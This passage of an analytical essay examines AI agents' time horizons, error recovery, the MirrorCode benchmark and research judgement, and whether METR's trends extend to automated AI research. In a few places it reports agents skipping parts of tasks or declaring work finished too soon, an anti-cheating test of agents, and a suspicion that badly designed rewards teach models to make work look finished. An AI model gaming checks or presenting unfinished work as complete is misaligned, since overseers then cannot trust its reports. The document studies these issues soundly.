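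Somebody could have written that condition down too, but writing down every condition takes a long time. The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each FrontierCode task, including the time to build and check it. No team will spend that long on a one-off request. Reviewing is much faster. In METR's repository, maintainers needed an average of 3.5 minutes to mark an agent's attempt, and one sentence is enough to tell an agent that its model is too slow.

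For software, a round or two of comments would probably recover a good part of the rejected work, if the reviewer can see the fault quickly. Research would benefit less because some of its requirements are unknown to everyone at the outset, so the instructions can't include them. For example, a team may not discover that speed matters until it decides to use the small model to filter billions of documents.

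### Whether the gap is narrowing

In the maintainer study, the adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic score, which would mean a widening gap, but the standard error is 5.5 points. When METR kept only the models that were the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and on scikit-learn alone it reversed. In the table of horizons, the ratio rises after the first model and then follows no clear pattern. METR's 95% interval for the difference in doubling time runs from 158 months in one direction to 2 months in the other, which is too wide to be informative.

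The reasons for rejection did change. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, many solutions went from failing the tests to being rejected only for poor code quality, and from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 the improvement was mostly in code quality. GPT-5, released between those two, was much weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models. Progress on unstated standards may therefore depend more on what each company trains for than on a general trend.

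Newer results are more encouraging. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that, from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, scores rose from 69.2% to 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, which relies on automatic tests, and from 13.4% to 29.3% on FrontierCode, which assesses whether work is mergeable. If these scores are treated as success rates, the odds of success rose by factors of 1.8 and 2.7, so mergeable work improved at least as fast. However, the comparison covers two models from one company, the benchmarks use different tasks, and broken tasks may be holding down the SWE-bench Pro figure.

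No published study has had maintainers review 2026 models' work on the issues METR used, which would be the cleanest way to measure the change. For software, the evidence so far suggests that agents' time horizons are shorter when their code must be mergeable, but it gives little reason to expect those horizons to grow at a different rate. That may be because companies are becoming able to train models for mergeability. METR raised this possibility in 2025, asking whether language models acting as judges could supply the training signal that tests supply for simpler goals. FrontierCode's graders already do something close to this, but they depend on maintainers who knew what they wanted and could describe it.

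## Sparse feedback and recovery from errors

When maintainers turn their unwritten standards into tests, an agent can also use those tests while it works to find and fix its mistakes before anyone else sees them.

Checks that are easy to run therefore help in two ways. An AI company can train a model on any task that a program can score, and an agent that can run the check itself can keep testing and repairing its work until it passes. Some tasks offer only the first benefit. In RE-Bench's scaling-law task, for example, a program scores the final answer, so a company could train on similar tasks, but the agent never sees the score during the run. A task is easy to verify if the agent can check its own progress easily and as often as it likes.

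In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reports from experience that agents do far better on tasks they can check themselves than on tasks only the company training them can check. Performance seems to drop much less between that second group and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. Training alone can't explain the larger drop, because companies can train on a task whether or not the agent sees its score.

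### A project with ten stages

Suppose a project has ten stages, each building on the one before, and an agent gets each stage right 80% of the time. Without checks, it gets all ten right 0.8¹⁰ of the time, or 11%. Now suppose a perfect check follows every stage and the agent can try each stage up to three times. If the tries are independent, a stage fails 0.2³ of the time, or 0.8%, and the whole project succeeds 0.992¹⁰ of the time, or 92%. The project is then more than eight times as likely to succeed, and takes about 12 attempts on average instead of ten.

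Research rarely meets these conditions. Starting with the third row, each row of the table makes one change to the 92% case, except the last, which combines three changes.

| Conditions | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| No checks | 11% |
| Perfect check, up to three independent tries per stage | 92% |
| The check misses one error in ten | 74% |
| The check misses half of the errors | 30% |
| Half of the failures would recur on every try | 34% |
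| Three of the ten stages allow only one try | 48% |
| Only the finished project has a check, with three complete tries | 29% |
| The check misses half of the errors, half of the failures recur, and three stages allow only one try | 16% |

Missed errors do a lot of damage because the agent has no reason to try again. If the check misses a share m of the errors, the agent retries with probability r = 0.2(1 − m), and with up to three tries the stage ends up right with probability 0.8(1 + r + r²). When m is a half, each stage has an 89% chance of ending up right, and even unlimited tries would raise the project's chance of success only from 30% to 31%. Many errors in machine learning are easy to miss. If test questions have leaked into the training data, for instance, the training run looks normal and the final score looks excellent.

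Retries also help less when the agent fails the same way each time, as GPT-5 did on about a third of METR's tasks near its time horizon. The 34% row assumes that the agent can never complete 10% of stages and that its other failures are random. A perfect check would at least detect the failures that retries can't fix, so a person could step in.

The most work is wasted when errors can be checked for only at the end of a project. For example, it may not be clear whether a data filtering method worked until someone has trained a model on the filtered data and tested it. With only a final check, the agent would need up to 23 complete attempts to match the 92% success rate.

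With the three changes in the last row, checking raises the success rate only from 11% to 16%. The example still favors the agent, because it assumes that somebody has already chosen the right ten stages.

### Rebuilding programs from their behaviour

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, worked with METR on *MirrorCode*, a benchmark with unusually good checks. An agent has to rebuild an entire command-line program without seeing its source code. The 25 programs include Unix utilities, interpreters, cryptography tools and bioinformatics software. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in June in *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

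The agent gets the program's documentation, some example tests, and a copy of the program that it can run on any input, so it can find out almost anything about what its own version should do. A separate tool runs its code against the visible tests without ending the session. On average, Epoch AI holds back 34% of the tests so that an agent can't pass by storing the expected answers in a table. A task counts as solved only if the new program reproduces the original's output exactly on every test. Scoring takes place on a separate system that doesn't contain the original, and when Epoch AI instructed agents to cheat, none succeeded.

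The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the program-rebuilding tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 32%. All the models reliably rebuilt the small programs, and none rebuilt any of the largest. One attempt at a large program ran for 19 days without human help and cost $2,600. Failed attempts usually passed at least 90% of the tests, but on a program with a thousand tests that can still mean a hundred wrong outputs.

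The best-known result is for gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code. Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions failed only one of the 2,001 tests, an unusual case in a rarely used command for editing dates. Under the benchmark's strict rule, this doesn't count as a solution, although few users would notice the difference.

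The models may have seen the original programs in training, since all of them are open-source. Epoch AI screened for memorisation. Agents rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on some they seemed to have memorised. So memorisation probably doesn't explain most of the results, though it may have helped.

Epoch AI's current leaderboard leaves out the small programs and has agents rebuild each of the other 15 in two languages, usually Go and the much less common Ada. Each attempt is limited to seven days and 10 billion tokens. Scores on this version aren't comparable with Opus 4.7's 56%.

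Agents do less well on Epoch AI's everyday work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others on tasks from the institute, and none met its standard for employees.

### Horizons twenty times longer

Greenblatt estimated that agents' 50% horizons are about 20 times longer on easy-to-verify software tasks that need few new ideas than on METR's suite. This was up from an earlier guess of 4 times, and Greenblatt thought a factor well above 100 was plausible. On tasks picked at random from the work inside AI companies, Greenblatt estimated that horizons are 2 to 3 times shorter than on METR's suite, and saw no sign that this gap was growing quickly.

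If horizons double every four months, a horizon 20 times longer puts easy-to-verify tasks about 17 months ahead of METR's trend, and one 2 to 3 times shorter puts the companies' internal tasks four to six months behind it. The internal tasks presumably include a lot of ordinary engineering, so the gap for research alone could be larger.

Greenblatt estimated that, as of 1 March 2026, the 50% horizon on easy-to-verify tasks was between a month and several years of human work, given a good scaffold and a budget similar to what a person would cost. Twenty times Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon is 240 hours, or about six working weeks, which is near the bottom of that range. The gotree estimate of 2 to 17 weeks is 7 to 57 times Opus 4.6's horizon. This is consistent with a factor of 20, but gotree is one of the best results from the newer Opus 4.7, whereas an agent fails half the time on tasks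 at its 50% horizon.

Greenblatt also tried two software projects that would take 3 to 30 person-years. After spending one to two hours writing guidance, which also served for other tasks, Greenblatt got what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work from the agents. In some respects, one of the programs came close to or beat a commercial product, but it lacked features, had bugs, and had low-quality code. The agents often set poor priorities and stopped too early. These mistakes didn't ruin the projects, because the agents could keep measuring and improving the result.

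Greenblatt thinks better scaffolds explain only part of the 20-fold gap. A good scaffold can have agents write a test suite and then check their work against it, but many of METR's tasks have less to test and are harder to improve step by step.

The gap may also reflect how easily the work of rebuilding a program can be divided. Someone can pick one failing test, run the original program to see the correct output, change the code, and rerun the other tests to make sure that nothing broke. A different person who knows very little about the project could do the next repair. A large team whose members each stayed for a few days might therefore finish a project that would take one person a year. METR's horizon is about serial work, which such a team could not split up, so by that standard the agents' horizon on these projects may be days rather than months.

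Epoch AI points out that an agent can't rebuild a program purely piece by piece, because it first has to devise a structure for the whole. But a program with a clumsy structure can still pass every MirrorCode test, and the low code quality in Greenblatt's projects suggests that agents are weaker at devising structure than at the rest of the work.

The finished programs are no less useful if the splitting objection is right. A company that can cheaply run a thousand copies of an agent may not care whether the job needed one long horizon or many short ones. But if splitting accounts for most of the 20-fold gap, the gap is weak evidence about research in which each experiment depends on understanding all the earlier ones.

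### How recovery could make growth faster than exponential

The half-life model, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing, gives a simple picture of what recovery does to a horizon. Suppose that an agent makes λ mistakes per hour of human work, and notices and repairs a share r of them. Only the others ruin the task, so

50% horizon = 0.693 / (λ(1 − r))

An agent that makes one mistake an hour and repairs 90% of its mistakes has a horizon of about 7 hours. The horizon rises to about 14 hours if the agent repairs 95%, and to about 28 hours if it repairs 97.5%. If the repair rate rose from 90% by one percentage point a month, the horizon would double in five months, double again in the next two and a half, and become infinite at ten months, when the repair rate reached 100%.

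An infinite horizon means only that success no longer falls below the chosen rate as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues noted that if an artificial general intelligence can do every task that human experts can, with a success rate of at least X%, its X% horizon is infinite. For horizons to become infinite by any particular date, they must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

An agent's horizon at higher success rates can stay short even when its 50% horizon is very long. An agent that repaired every mistake on 60% of tasks but lacked a necessary skill for the rest would have an infinite 50% horizon. It would have no 80% horizon unless the tasks it couldn't do were mostly long. Something like this may explain Greenblatt's forecast for the end of 2026, which combines a 50% horizon of years to decades on easy-to-verify tasks with a 90% horizon of hours or days.

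The argument relies on a weak assumption, that the repair rate rises steadily. If the share of mistakes that an agent misses halves at regular intervals, horizons keep doubling at a constant rate. That could happen if agents learn to catch one kind of mistake after another, each rarer and harder to notice than the last. Growth would speed up if they developed a general habit of noticing that something is wrong.

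Greenblatt thinks that growth on easy-to-verify tasks is already well past the point where it speeds up. Mistakes on these tasks are easier to spot and repair, so agents need less general ability to reach that point. One way to check this is with MirrorCode, where Epoch AI estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%, so the odds of success roughly tripled in a year. If success on MirrorCode falls with task length at the slopes METR has fitted to recent models, between about 0.6 and 1, then horizons grew by a factor of three to six. METR's trend for the period is at least as fast. The comparison is crude because nobody has fitted a curve of success against task length to MirrorCode, but it doesn't support an unusually fast trend on easy-to-verify work.

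### Whether agents notice their mistakes

Older agents often failed to recover even when the computer reported an error. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, released about a year later, and assigned each failure to one category.

| Failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Abandoning the task too early | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
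| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

The fall in repeated actions is very unlikely to be due to chance. In one run, GPT-4 Turbo put a stray backslash in a file and repeatedly tried to fix it before giving up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also got stuck while editing a file, but eventually rewrote the whole file from scratch.

The rise in early abandonment is less certain, because the samples are small enough that it could be due to chance and o1's failures came from harder tasks. But it matters more for research. For Kwa and colleagues, early abandonment includes submitting an answer without checking it, often before looking at all the necessary information. More than a year later, the agents in Greenblatt's software projects still tended to treat their work as finished too soon.

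The agents METR studied recovered best from mistakes when they received a clear sign that they were wrong. In one task, the instructions mentioned a file that explained how to use an unfamiliar interface. The agents usually guessed the commands and opened the file only after getting an error message. Two of the hardest tasks for their length required agents to work out a hidden function, with a penalty for each probe. The agents often couldn't tell whether their answers to such tasks were correct. A flawed experiment that runs to completion produces no error message, so nothing would prompt an agent with these habits to check it again.

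Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested this with a deliberately simple task, repeatedly looking up a number and adding it to a running total. According to the summary in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), accuracy per step fell as the run went on, and past errors in the model's context led to further errors, an effect called self-conditioning. Increasing the model's size from 4 to 32 billion parameters didn't help, but letting it reason in writing before each answer removed the effect.

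*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that telling models to check their own work wasn't enough. Models that already reasoned in writing overthought the problem, and others used up their context sooner. Keeping only the most recent steps in the context worked much better, because the models saw fewer of their old errors. This suits a running total, where the model needs only the latest value, but a researcher who forgot last week's failed experiments would repeat them.

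Current agents reason in writing, so self-conditioning may be a smaller problem for them than the first experiments suggested. But noticing that an experiment answered the wrong question is much harder than correcting a wrong sum.

*ReflectPO* (2026) measured recovery on longer tasks involving conversation and tools. The model it tested, Qwen3-8B, made at least one error in 79% of runs on one benchmark and 96% on another. According to a stronger model used as the judge, Qwen3-8B later recovered from only about 19% of its wrong steps. It corrected every error in about 14% of the runs that contained any. Under the half-life formula above, repairing 19% of mistakes lengthens a horizon by less than a quarter. Qwen3-8B is far smaller than the models behind METR's recent results, so these rates are probably a poor guide to the best agents.

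Other work treats recovery as something the software around the agent can provide. *When to Intervene?* (2026) collected 1,403 errors from 1,259 runs of agents using websites and computers, and used them to build a method that predicts whether an agent will fix an error without help. A supervisor who interrupts too early may prevent a repair the agent was about to make.

An early error can also spread into later files and decisions until no single correction undoes it. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore saves matching checkpoints of the agent's context and its environment, so the agent can return to an earlier state and start again with notes on what went wrong. This method raised success rates on long engineering tasks across several models. The method works only if the agent realises that it should go back and someone can restore the environment, and it can't recover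 the computing time used by a bad training run.

### Why long tasks fail

Longer tasks give agents more chances to make a random mistake, but this can't fully explain why agents fail at them more often, because repeated attempts at the same task usually have the same result.

Self-conditioning would make an agent perform worse as a run goes on. So would a lack of practice, if companies train models mostly on short runs because they are cheaper, and a long record of the model's own actions is therefore unlike anything in its training. The gotree result is evidence against either being the main obstacle, since an agent that could be defeated by slips or a long history could hardly have worked for 14 hours and produced a nearly perfect program.

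Specialised knowledge is a weaker explanation, at least for METR's tasks. The longer ones rely more on fields such as cryptography and machine learning, but models know a great deal about both.

Poor management of time and money seems to matter more for research. In an eight-hour RE-Bench task, an agent must decide how long to spend on each idea and when to abandon it. Greenblatt found Opus 4.5 too reluctant to spend resources and Opus 4.6 somewhat wasteful. On a machine learning optimisation task, agents also lost a lot of time waiting for runs to finish.

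Long tasks also tend to leave more decisions open, and agents often make those decisions badly. This explanation best fits the contrast between MirrorCode and other long work, because a program that supplies the right answer on demand replaces much of the judgement an engineer would otherwise need. But MirrorCode's tasks also split easily into small repairs, and no published experiment separates the two effects. An experiment could do so by giving agents the same long project with and without access to the tests. If they did much worse without the tests, the objection about splitting would be much weaker, since the project could be split equally well in both versions.

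### Which research steps have cheap checks

Some machine learning research is easy to verify, but Greenblatt doesn't think such work makes up much of what AI companies currently do. The table sorts common steps largely by Greenblatt's account.

| Research step | How an agent could check it | Cost of a check |
|---|---|---|
| Write a faster version of an exactly specified experiment | Compare small runs with a slow version known to be correct | Low |
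| Build a well-specified internal tool | Run tests | Low |
| Improve a prompt or scaffold | Run a good, cheap benchmark | Low |
| Try an idea on a very small model | Train and test the small model | Low |
| Build training environments for agents | Inspect them, or train a model on them | Uncertain |
| Collect and clean training data | Inspect samples, or train a model on the data | Uncertain |
| Speed up a full-scale training run | Carry out large runs | High |
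| Choose how to train a large model | Carry out large runs | High |

Some of these, such as training environments, are hard to classify. A program can confirm that an environment runs and returns a score, but it can't easily confirm that the score rewards the right behaviour. It is also unclear how much harm it does if a moderate share of environments are flawed. Companies are still producing and using environments in large numbers, and *ProgramGym* (2026) adds environments for program reproduction, the same kind of task as MirrorCode's.

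Some speedups to training code are much harder to check than others. If the faster code must give the same output as the old code, a small comparison will catch most mistakes. But some optimisations change the learning process, for example by letting parts of the system work from slightly outdated information, and it may take a large training run to find out whether that harms the final model.

OpenRSI, an open research community, is building a benchmark from model-development projects like these and lists the computing time for one run of each. A pre-training task, whose largest model has about 2.5 billion parameters, takes 18,432 hours on an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. A task in which agents use reinforcement learning to improve a 122-billion-parameter model takes 20,864 hours. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, one run of the pre-training task costs about $37,000, nearly 150 times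 as much as rebuilding gotree. Both tasks have a clear goal and a fixed scoring program, so the only difficulty is the price of each check.

Both benefits are much smaller when checks are expensive. An agent can't try three versions of every stage if each try costs $37,000, and a company can't let a model practise on thousands of such runs. Greenblatt thinks skills learned on cheaper experiments might carry over, and that companies can afford some practice with costly ones. But to get more out of scarce computing time than the best human researchers do, an agent would have to be at least as good as they are at judging which experiments to run.

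Researchers already avoid the cost by testing ideas on small models first. These tests are cheaper but miss some errors, and the ten-stage example shows how quickly missed errors add up. A change that helps a model with 500 million parameters may do nothing for one a thousand times larger, and a team may not find out until it has paid for the large run.

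## Judgement in research that has no automatic score

Before paying for a large run, a research team has to decide whether the result from a small model is convincing enough. No program can score this decision when the team makes it, and even the large run will test only the option the team chose. Research judgement is the ability to choose questions, design experiments and interpret results well without such a score.

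Suppose a new way of filtering training data raises a small model's benchmark score by half a point. A researcher needs knowledge to recognise that scores on this benchmark often vary by that much between random seeds, coding skill to set up more runs, and persistence to finish them. The researcher also needs judgement to decide whether more seeds are worth running, whether the benchmark measures what the filter is meant to improve, and when to drop the idea for a better one. An agent with perfect coding skill and unlimited persistence but poor judgement could spend a month improving a filter that nobody needs.

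In the April post on easy-to-verify tasks, Greenblatt uses "taste" and "judgment" together to mean the ability to make good decisions in cases that aren't straightforward. By that definition, ordinary programming also needs judgement, for instance to structure a large program. Greenblatt thinks agents' judgement is quite bad in many fields, mostly those where reinforcement learning is hard to apply.

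### When the task comes with a score

RE-Bench tasks leave some room for judgement, but what counts as a better result is fixed in advance. In its March note, METR compared Claude Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 on the public tasks that Opus 4.5 sometimes failed, four of which come from RE-Bench.

| What the agent has to do | Opus 4.5 success rate | Opus 4.6 success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Train a small language model to answer questions, using reinforcement learning | 0% | 100% |
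| Build a scaffold with which an older model solves programming contest problems in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Predict the best settings for a training run too large to try | 25% | 86% |
| Repair a network with scrambled embeddings | 50% | 100% |

Opus 4.5 already passed the suite's fifth RE-Bench task every time. Because METR listed only tasks that Opus 4.5 sometimes failed, luck alone would produce some improvement, but it is unlikely to explain four results this good. The pass mark probably exaggerates the jump. If most of Opus 4.5's attempts fell just below the pass mark, a modest gain would turn nearly all of them into passes.

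The third task gives the most evidence about judgement because the agent never sees its score. It has to decide which small runs to do and how far to trust their results. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% of its attempts, so current agents can make sound experimental choices without seeing a score, at least when the goal is exact. However, published papers explain how to fit scaling laws, so an agent that knows those papers has less to decide.

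Results were worse when the goal was open-ended. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, some centred on research and development. The model solved tasks that no public model METR had previously tested could solve. But on a separate, more open-ended research task, it focused on the wrong measures of success and prioritised the wrong information. METR thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. One open-ended task is very little evidence, but a general lack of ability can't explain the contrast, because the same model did both kinds of work.

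METR has since used tasks of this kind. Its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 included Sunlight, in which the agent carries out open-ended research and writes a report (METR, 2026). Later that month, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten working days. One was a version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. After evaluating Mythos 5.2, METR still thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

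### Designing evaluations and grading arguments

Two tests in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues are meant to assess judgement more directly. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers rated them. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review.

Designing an evaluation is a small research project. The designer has to pick an ability that matters, find a task that reveals it, and foresee how a model might score well without having it. A program can confirm that the evaluation runs and produces a number, but somebody still has to judge whether that number is useful.

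The same account describes newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, and models from a year ago as "clearly below the bar". This seems to conflict with the finding that no design was useful. Both can be true if the bar was lower than usefulness, for example if a proposal only had to be good enough to discuss with a colleague. On that reading, the older models' proposals were not worth discussing, while the newer models' proposals sometimes are, though nobody at METR would use them.

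Poor judgement may not fully explain why the model's proposals did badly. Unlike METR's staff, a model doesn't know which evaluations METR has already tried and which it lacks. Newsroom America mentions no proposals by people for comparison, so a capable outsider might have done badly too.

In the other test, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. METR's evaluations of Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 used a collection of rated arguments called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, and the November test probably did too. A model's rating of an argument, unlike an evaluation design, can be scored automatically once people have rated the same argument. An AI company could therefore train for this test, even though an agent taking it cannot check its own answers.

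This may be weak evidence about machine learning. Greenblatt thinks taste doesn't currently carry over well from one field to another. If so, a model could judge philosophy poorly and training experiments well, or the reverse. The evaluation-design test is much closer to machine learning research.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist about to join the UC Berkeley faculty, told MIT Technology Review that the more creative evaluations were a welcome change. Kapoor wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks and thought a fuller understanding would take much more work. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

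### Weeks of routine research, days of hard research

Early in 2026, Greenblatt tried to automate whole research projects with agents coordinated by a purpose-built program. The projects were empirical AI safety studies, mostly straightforward and fairly well specified. The agents completed stretches of work that would have taken a person working without AI between a day and a few weeks.

At first the main obstacle was a lack of thoroughness. Opus 4.5 consistently failed to finish the full task to Greenblatt's standard, and often skipped large parts of it. Better prompts and coordination mostly fixed this. The remaining problem was poor judgement. The agents made somewhat bad choices, or thought a result was good when it wasn't. Greenblatt often compensated by having them do a project far more thoroughly than a person would, including a lot of low-value work.

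That remedy depends on cheap experiments. Suppose one in four of a good researcher's ideas works, but only one in 20 of an agent's does. On average, the researcher needs four experiments to find an idea that works, and the agent needs 20. At $10 per experiment, the difference is $160, which hardly matters. At $37,000, about the price of one run of the pre-training task in OpenRSI's planned benchmark, the researcher spends $148,000 and the agent spends $740,000.

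Greenblatt also gave the agents a hard problem in AI research and development, which was to improve something that people had already optimised well. The agents made about as much progress as a strong human professional would make in a few days to a little over a week. They weren't very good at coming up with ideas, choosing which to investigate or deciding how much time to spend on each, and they spent most of their effort on small adjustments.

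The agents could easily measure every attempt at this problem, as they could in Greenblatt's software projects, where they got much further. Easy checks evidently help much less when the obvious improvements are gone and progress depends on a new idea. All of these figures are one person's tentative estimates, though, and nobody did the same projects by hand for comparison.

Greenblatt suspects that some of the apparent stupidity in these projects comes from misalignment or badly designed training rewards rather than a lack of taste. Such rewards can teach a model to make work look finished. If Greenblatt is right, a company might fix part of the problem by changing the rewards, without improving the model's research judgement.

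Some mistakes were also obvious to a person who knew little about the project, usually because the agent had lost sight of the larger aim. For the software projects, Greenblatt expected 15 minutes of tips from a person every day or so to help a lot, although the agents weren't very good at taking advice.

### Experts' verdicts on finished research

People also find research ideas hard to judge before anyone has tried them. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers in natural language processing and randomly assigned each an idea written by either an expert or a language model. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper about it, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from.

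An earlier study by the same group had found that reviewers considered a model's ideas more novel than experts' ideas. After the ideas were tested in experiments, the model's scores fell significantly more than the experts' on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality, and the experts' ideas ended up ahead on many of these measures. People ran all the experiments, so weak coding by an agent can't account for the drop.

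If this holds for other kinds of proposal, people who rate an agent's plans without carrying them out will tend to rate them too highly, and METR's "borderline above the bar" might be optimistic.

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of agents from Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, that proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and wrote whole papers on the results. With the organisers' agreement, Sakana submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. One got an average score of 6.33 out of 10, high enough for acceptance, and Sakana then withdrew it as planned. Sakana's own staff judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

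The rate of one acceptable paper in three overstates the system's success, because workshops accept a much larger share of submissions than the main conference does, and Sakana's staff had picked the three papers from a larger number that the system produced. The staff, not the system, therefore exercised the research judgement needed to choose which results deserved publication.

Both studies used models that are long out of date, so their results are a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026. But current models also fell short when Epoch AI tried them on its everyday work.

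### Whether research can have a time horizon

Greenblatt's figures of days and weeks are estimates of how long a person would have needed to get as far as the agent did. Unlike a time horizon, such an estimate doesn't require deciding whether the agent succeeded or failed. This seems the more natural measure for research, but somebody has to guess the human time, and guesses about work that no person has done are unreliable.

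Measuring human times accurately would take a lot of labour. If people's times varied as much as they do on METR's own tasks, researchers would need to average about 20 of them to get within 25% of the true length four times out of five. For a single three-month project, that would take five years of labour. Times presumably vary more in research, since they can depend on how soon each person tries the right idea.

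Degrees of success are easier to deal with. *WeirdML*, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems, scores a model by the accuracy it reaches. *WeirdML Time Horizons* treats different levels of accuracy on one problem as separate tasks and uses language models to estimate how long each would take a human. Calibrating those estimates against the author's own for three of the problems made the horizons 3 to 8 times shorter, with a doubling time of 5.7 months.

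The author had good reason to doubt the longest estimates. Someone with weeks or months to spend on a dataset can simulate more data, work out how the original data was generated, or label examples by hand, and so may solve a different and easier problem than the one the estimator had in mind.

Good projects that fail are harder to score. If only a third of well-chosen research ideas work out, an agent with perfect judgement would succeed a third of the time and have no 50% horizon. Counting a well-run experiment with a negative result as a success avoids this, but then somebody has to judge whether the experiment was worth running, because there is no automatic test for that.

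Even a few impossible tasks can distort a horizon badly. Suppose that nobody could complete a share q of the tasks, whatever their length, and that the agent's success on the rest follows METR's curve with slope β. Its 80% horizon is then shorter by a factor of

(0.2 / (0.2 − q))^(1/β)

With β between 0.6 and 1, the 80% horizon is 2 to 3 times shorter if 10% of the tasks are impossible, and 4 to 10 times shorter if 15% are. If 20% are impossible, there is no 80% horizon.

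This matters for the most pessimistic figures on work inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons on tasks inside OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart for the same models. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Its September comparison implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

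One objection Naam responds to is that some of the tasks were impossible. By the formula above, impossible tasks could account for the whole 33-fold gap if they made up between 17% and 20% of the total. That share is high, but not absurd for real requests, since the person asking often doesn't know whether the task can be done. The extrapolated horizons are also uncertain, because they come from converting a general index of benchmark scores into METR's hours, and METR had not measured them itself. Agents very probably do worse on this work than on METR's tasks, but the 33-fold gap is not a reliable measure of the effect of poor judgement.

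A time horizon for research would also have to specify how much help the agent gets. In its January note, METR asked whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI could replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it could do the project entirely alone. METR saw no right answer because it has no tasks in which an agent exchanges messages with a person. The difference between the two could be large if Greenblatt is right about the value of 15 minutes of tips a day.

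*The “Length” of “Horizons”* raises a broader doubt about whether the difficulty of tasks as different as discovering the laws of electromagnetism and factoring an enormous number can be measured in a common unit of time. This is a serious problem for a general measure of AI ability, but it is less serious within machine learning research, where teams already plan projects in weeks and months of work, even if their estimates are often wrong.

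The most workable way to define a time horizon for open-ended research may be to compare agents with people. An agent and several researchers would each get the same open question and the same resources, and judges would rank their reports without knowing who wrote them. The horizon would be the project length at which judges preferred the agent's report half the time. This method would allow for negative results, since the researchers' projects could fail too, and it would not need a pass mark.

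METR's original RE-Bench study, from 2024, made a similar comparison with automatic scores. The best agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. The experts scored slightly higher than the agents with eight hours and twice as high with 32. Repeating this for open-ended research would mean paying experts for weeks at a time and then paying other experts to read the results. The judges would still be giving first impressions, which Si and colleagues found misleading for ideas that nobody had yet carried out.

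### Whether judgement is improving more slowly

Greenblatt believes that taste and judgement are improving substantially more slowly than agents' general skill at carrying out tasks. One possible reason is that a model acquires taste mainly from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict large amounts of text. Greenblatt estimates that pretraining progress is perhaps two to three times slower than AI progress overall. Reinforcement learning can also improve taste, but only in the fields where a company applies it.

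If that carried over to time horizons, the horizon for work limited by judgement would double every 8 to 12 months, while the ordinary horizon doubles every four. Over two years, the ordinary horizon would grow 64-fold and the judgement-limited one only 4- to 8-fold, so the two would differ in growth rate as well as level. But the conversion is speculative, and Greenblatt expected pretraining to advance unusually fast in 2026, which could remove much of the difference.

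Models' judgement in evaluation design improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. But two verbal grades can't be turned into a doubling time, so the available measurements don't show whether this improvement is large or small compared with the roughly tenfold growth in METR's time horizons over a year.

The closest evidence to a trend comes from Naam. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. But four months is a short record, and employees may give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hold down the measured horizon even if agents were getting better at every kind of task. The internal tasks also don't test only judgement, because missing context and vague instructions make them harder too.

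METR's task suite can't show how good agents' judgement is in research without an automatic score, because every task in it has one. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* had GPT-5.4 rate those tasks, so it could hardly have detected a weakness that appears mainly when there is no score.

Slow improvement in taste might also matter less than it seems. To use scarce computing time better than the best human experts, agents would need research taste as good as theirs, which Greenblatt put at least several years away at the current rate. But as Greenblatt understands it, much of today's progress in AI comes from fairly uninteresting research, where a very fast engineer with unremarkable taste would be a great help. With moderately better judgement, agents could do that engineer's job, taking ideas from people and working on them alone for what would be months of human labour.

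## Whether the trend can be extended to research

Anyone who uses METR's chart to predict when agents will automate research is relying on an argument with four premises:

1. Time horizons on clean tasks, which have precise instructions and automatic scores, have grown exponentially.
2. That growth will continue.
3. Horizons on research tasks are shorter but double just as often, so research differs in level and not in growth rate.
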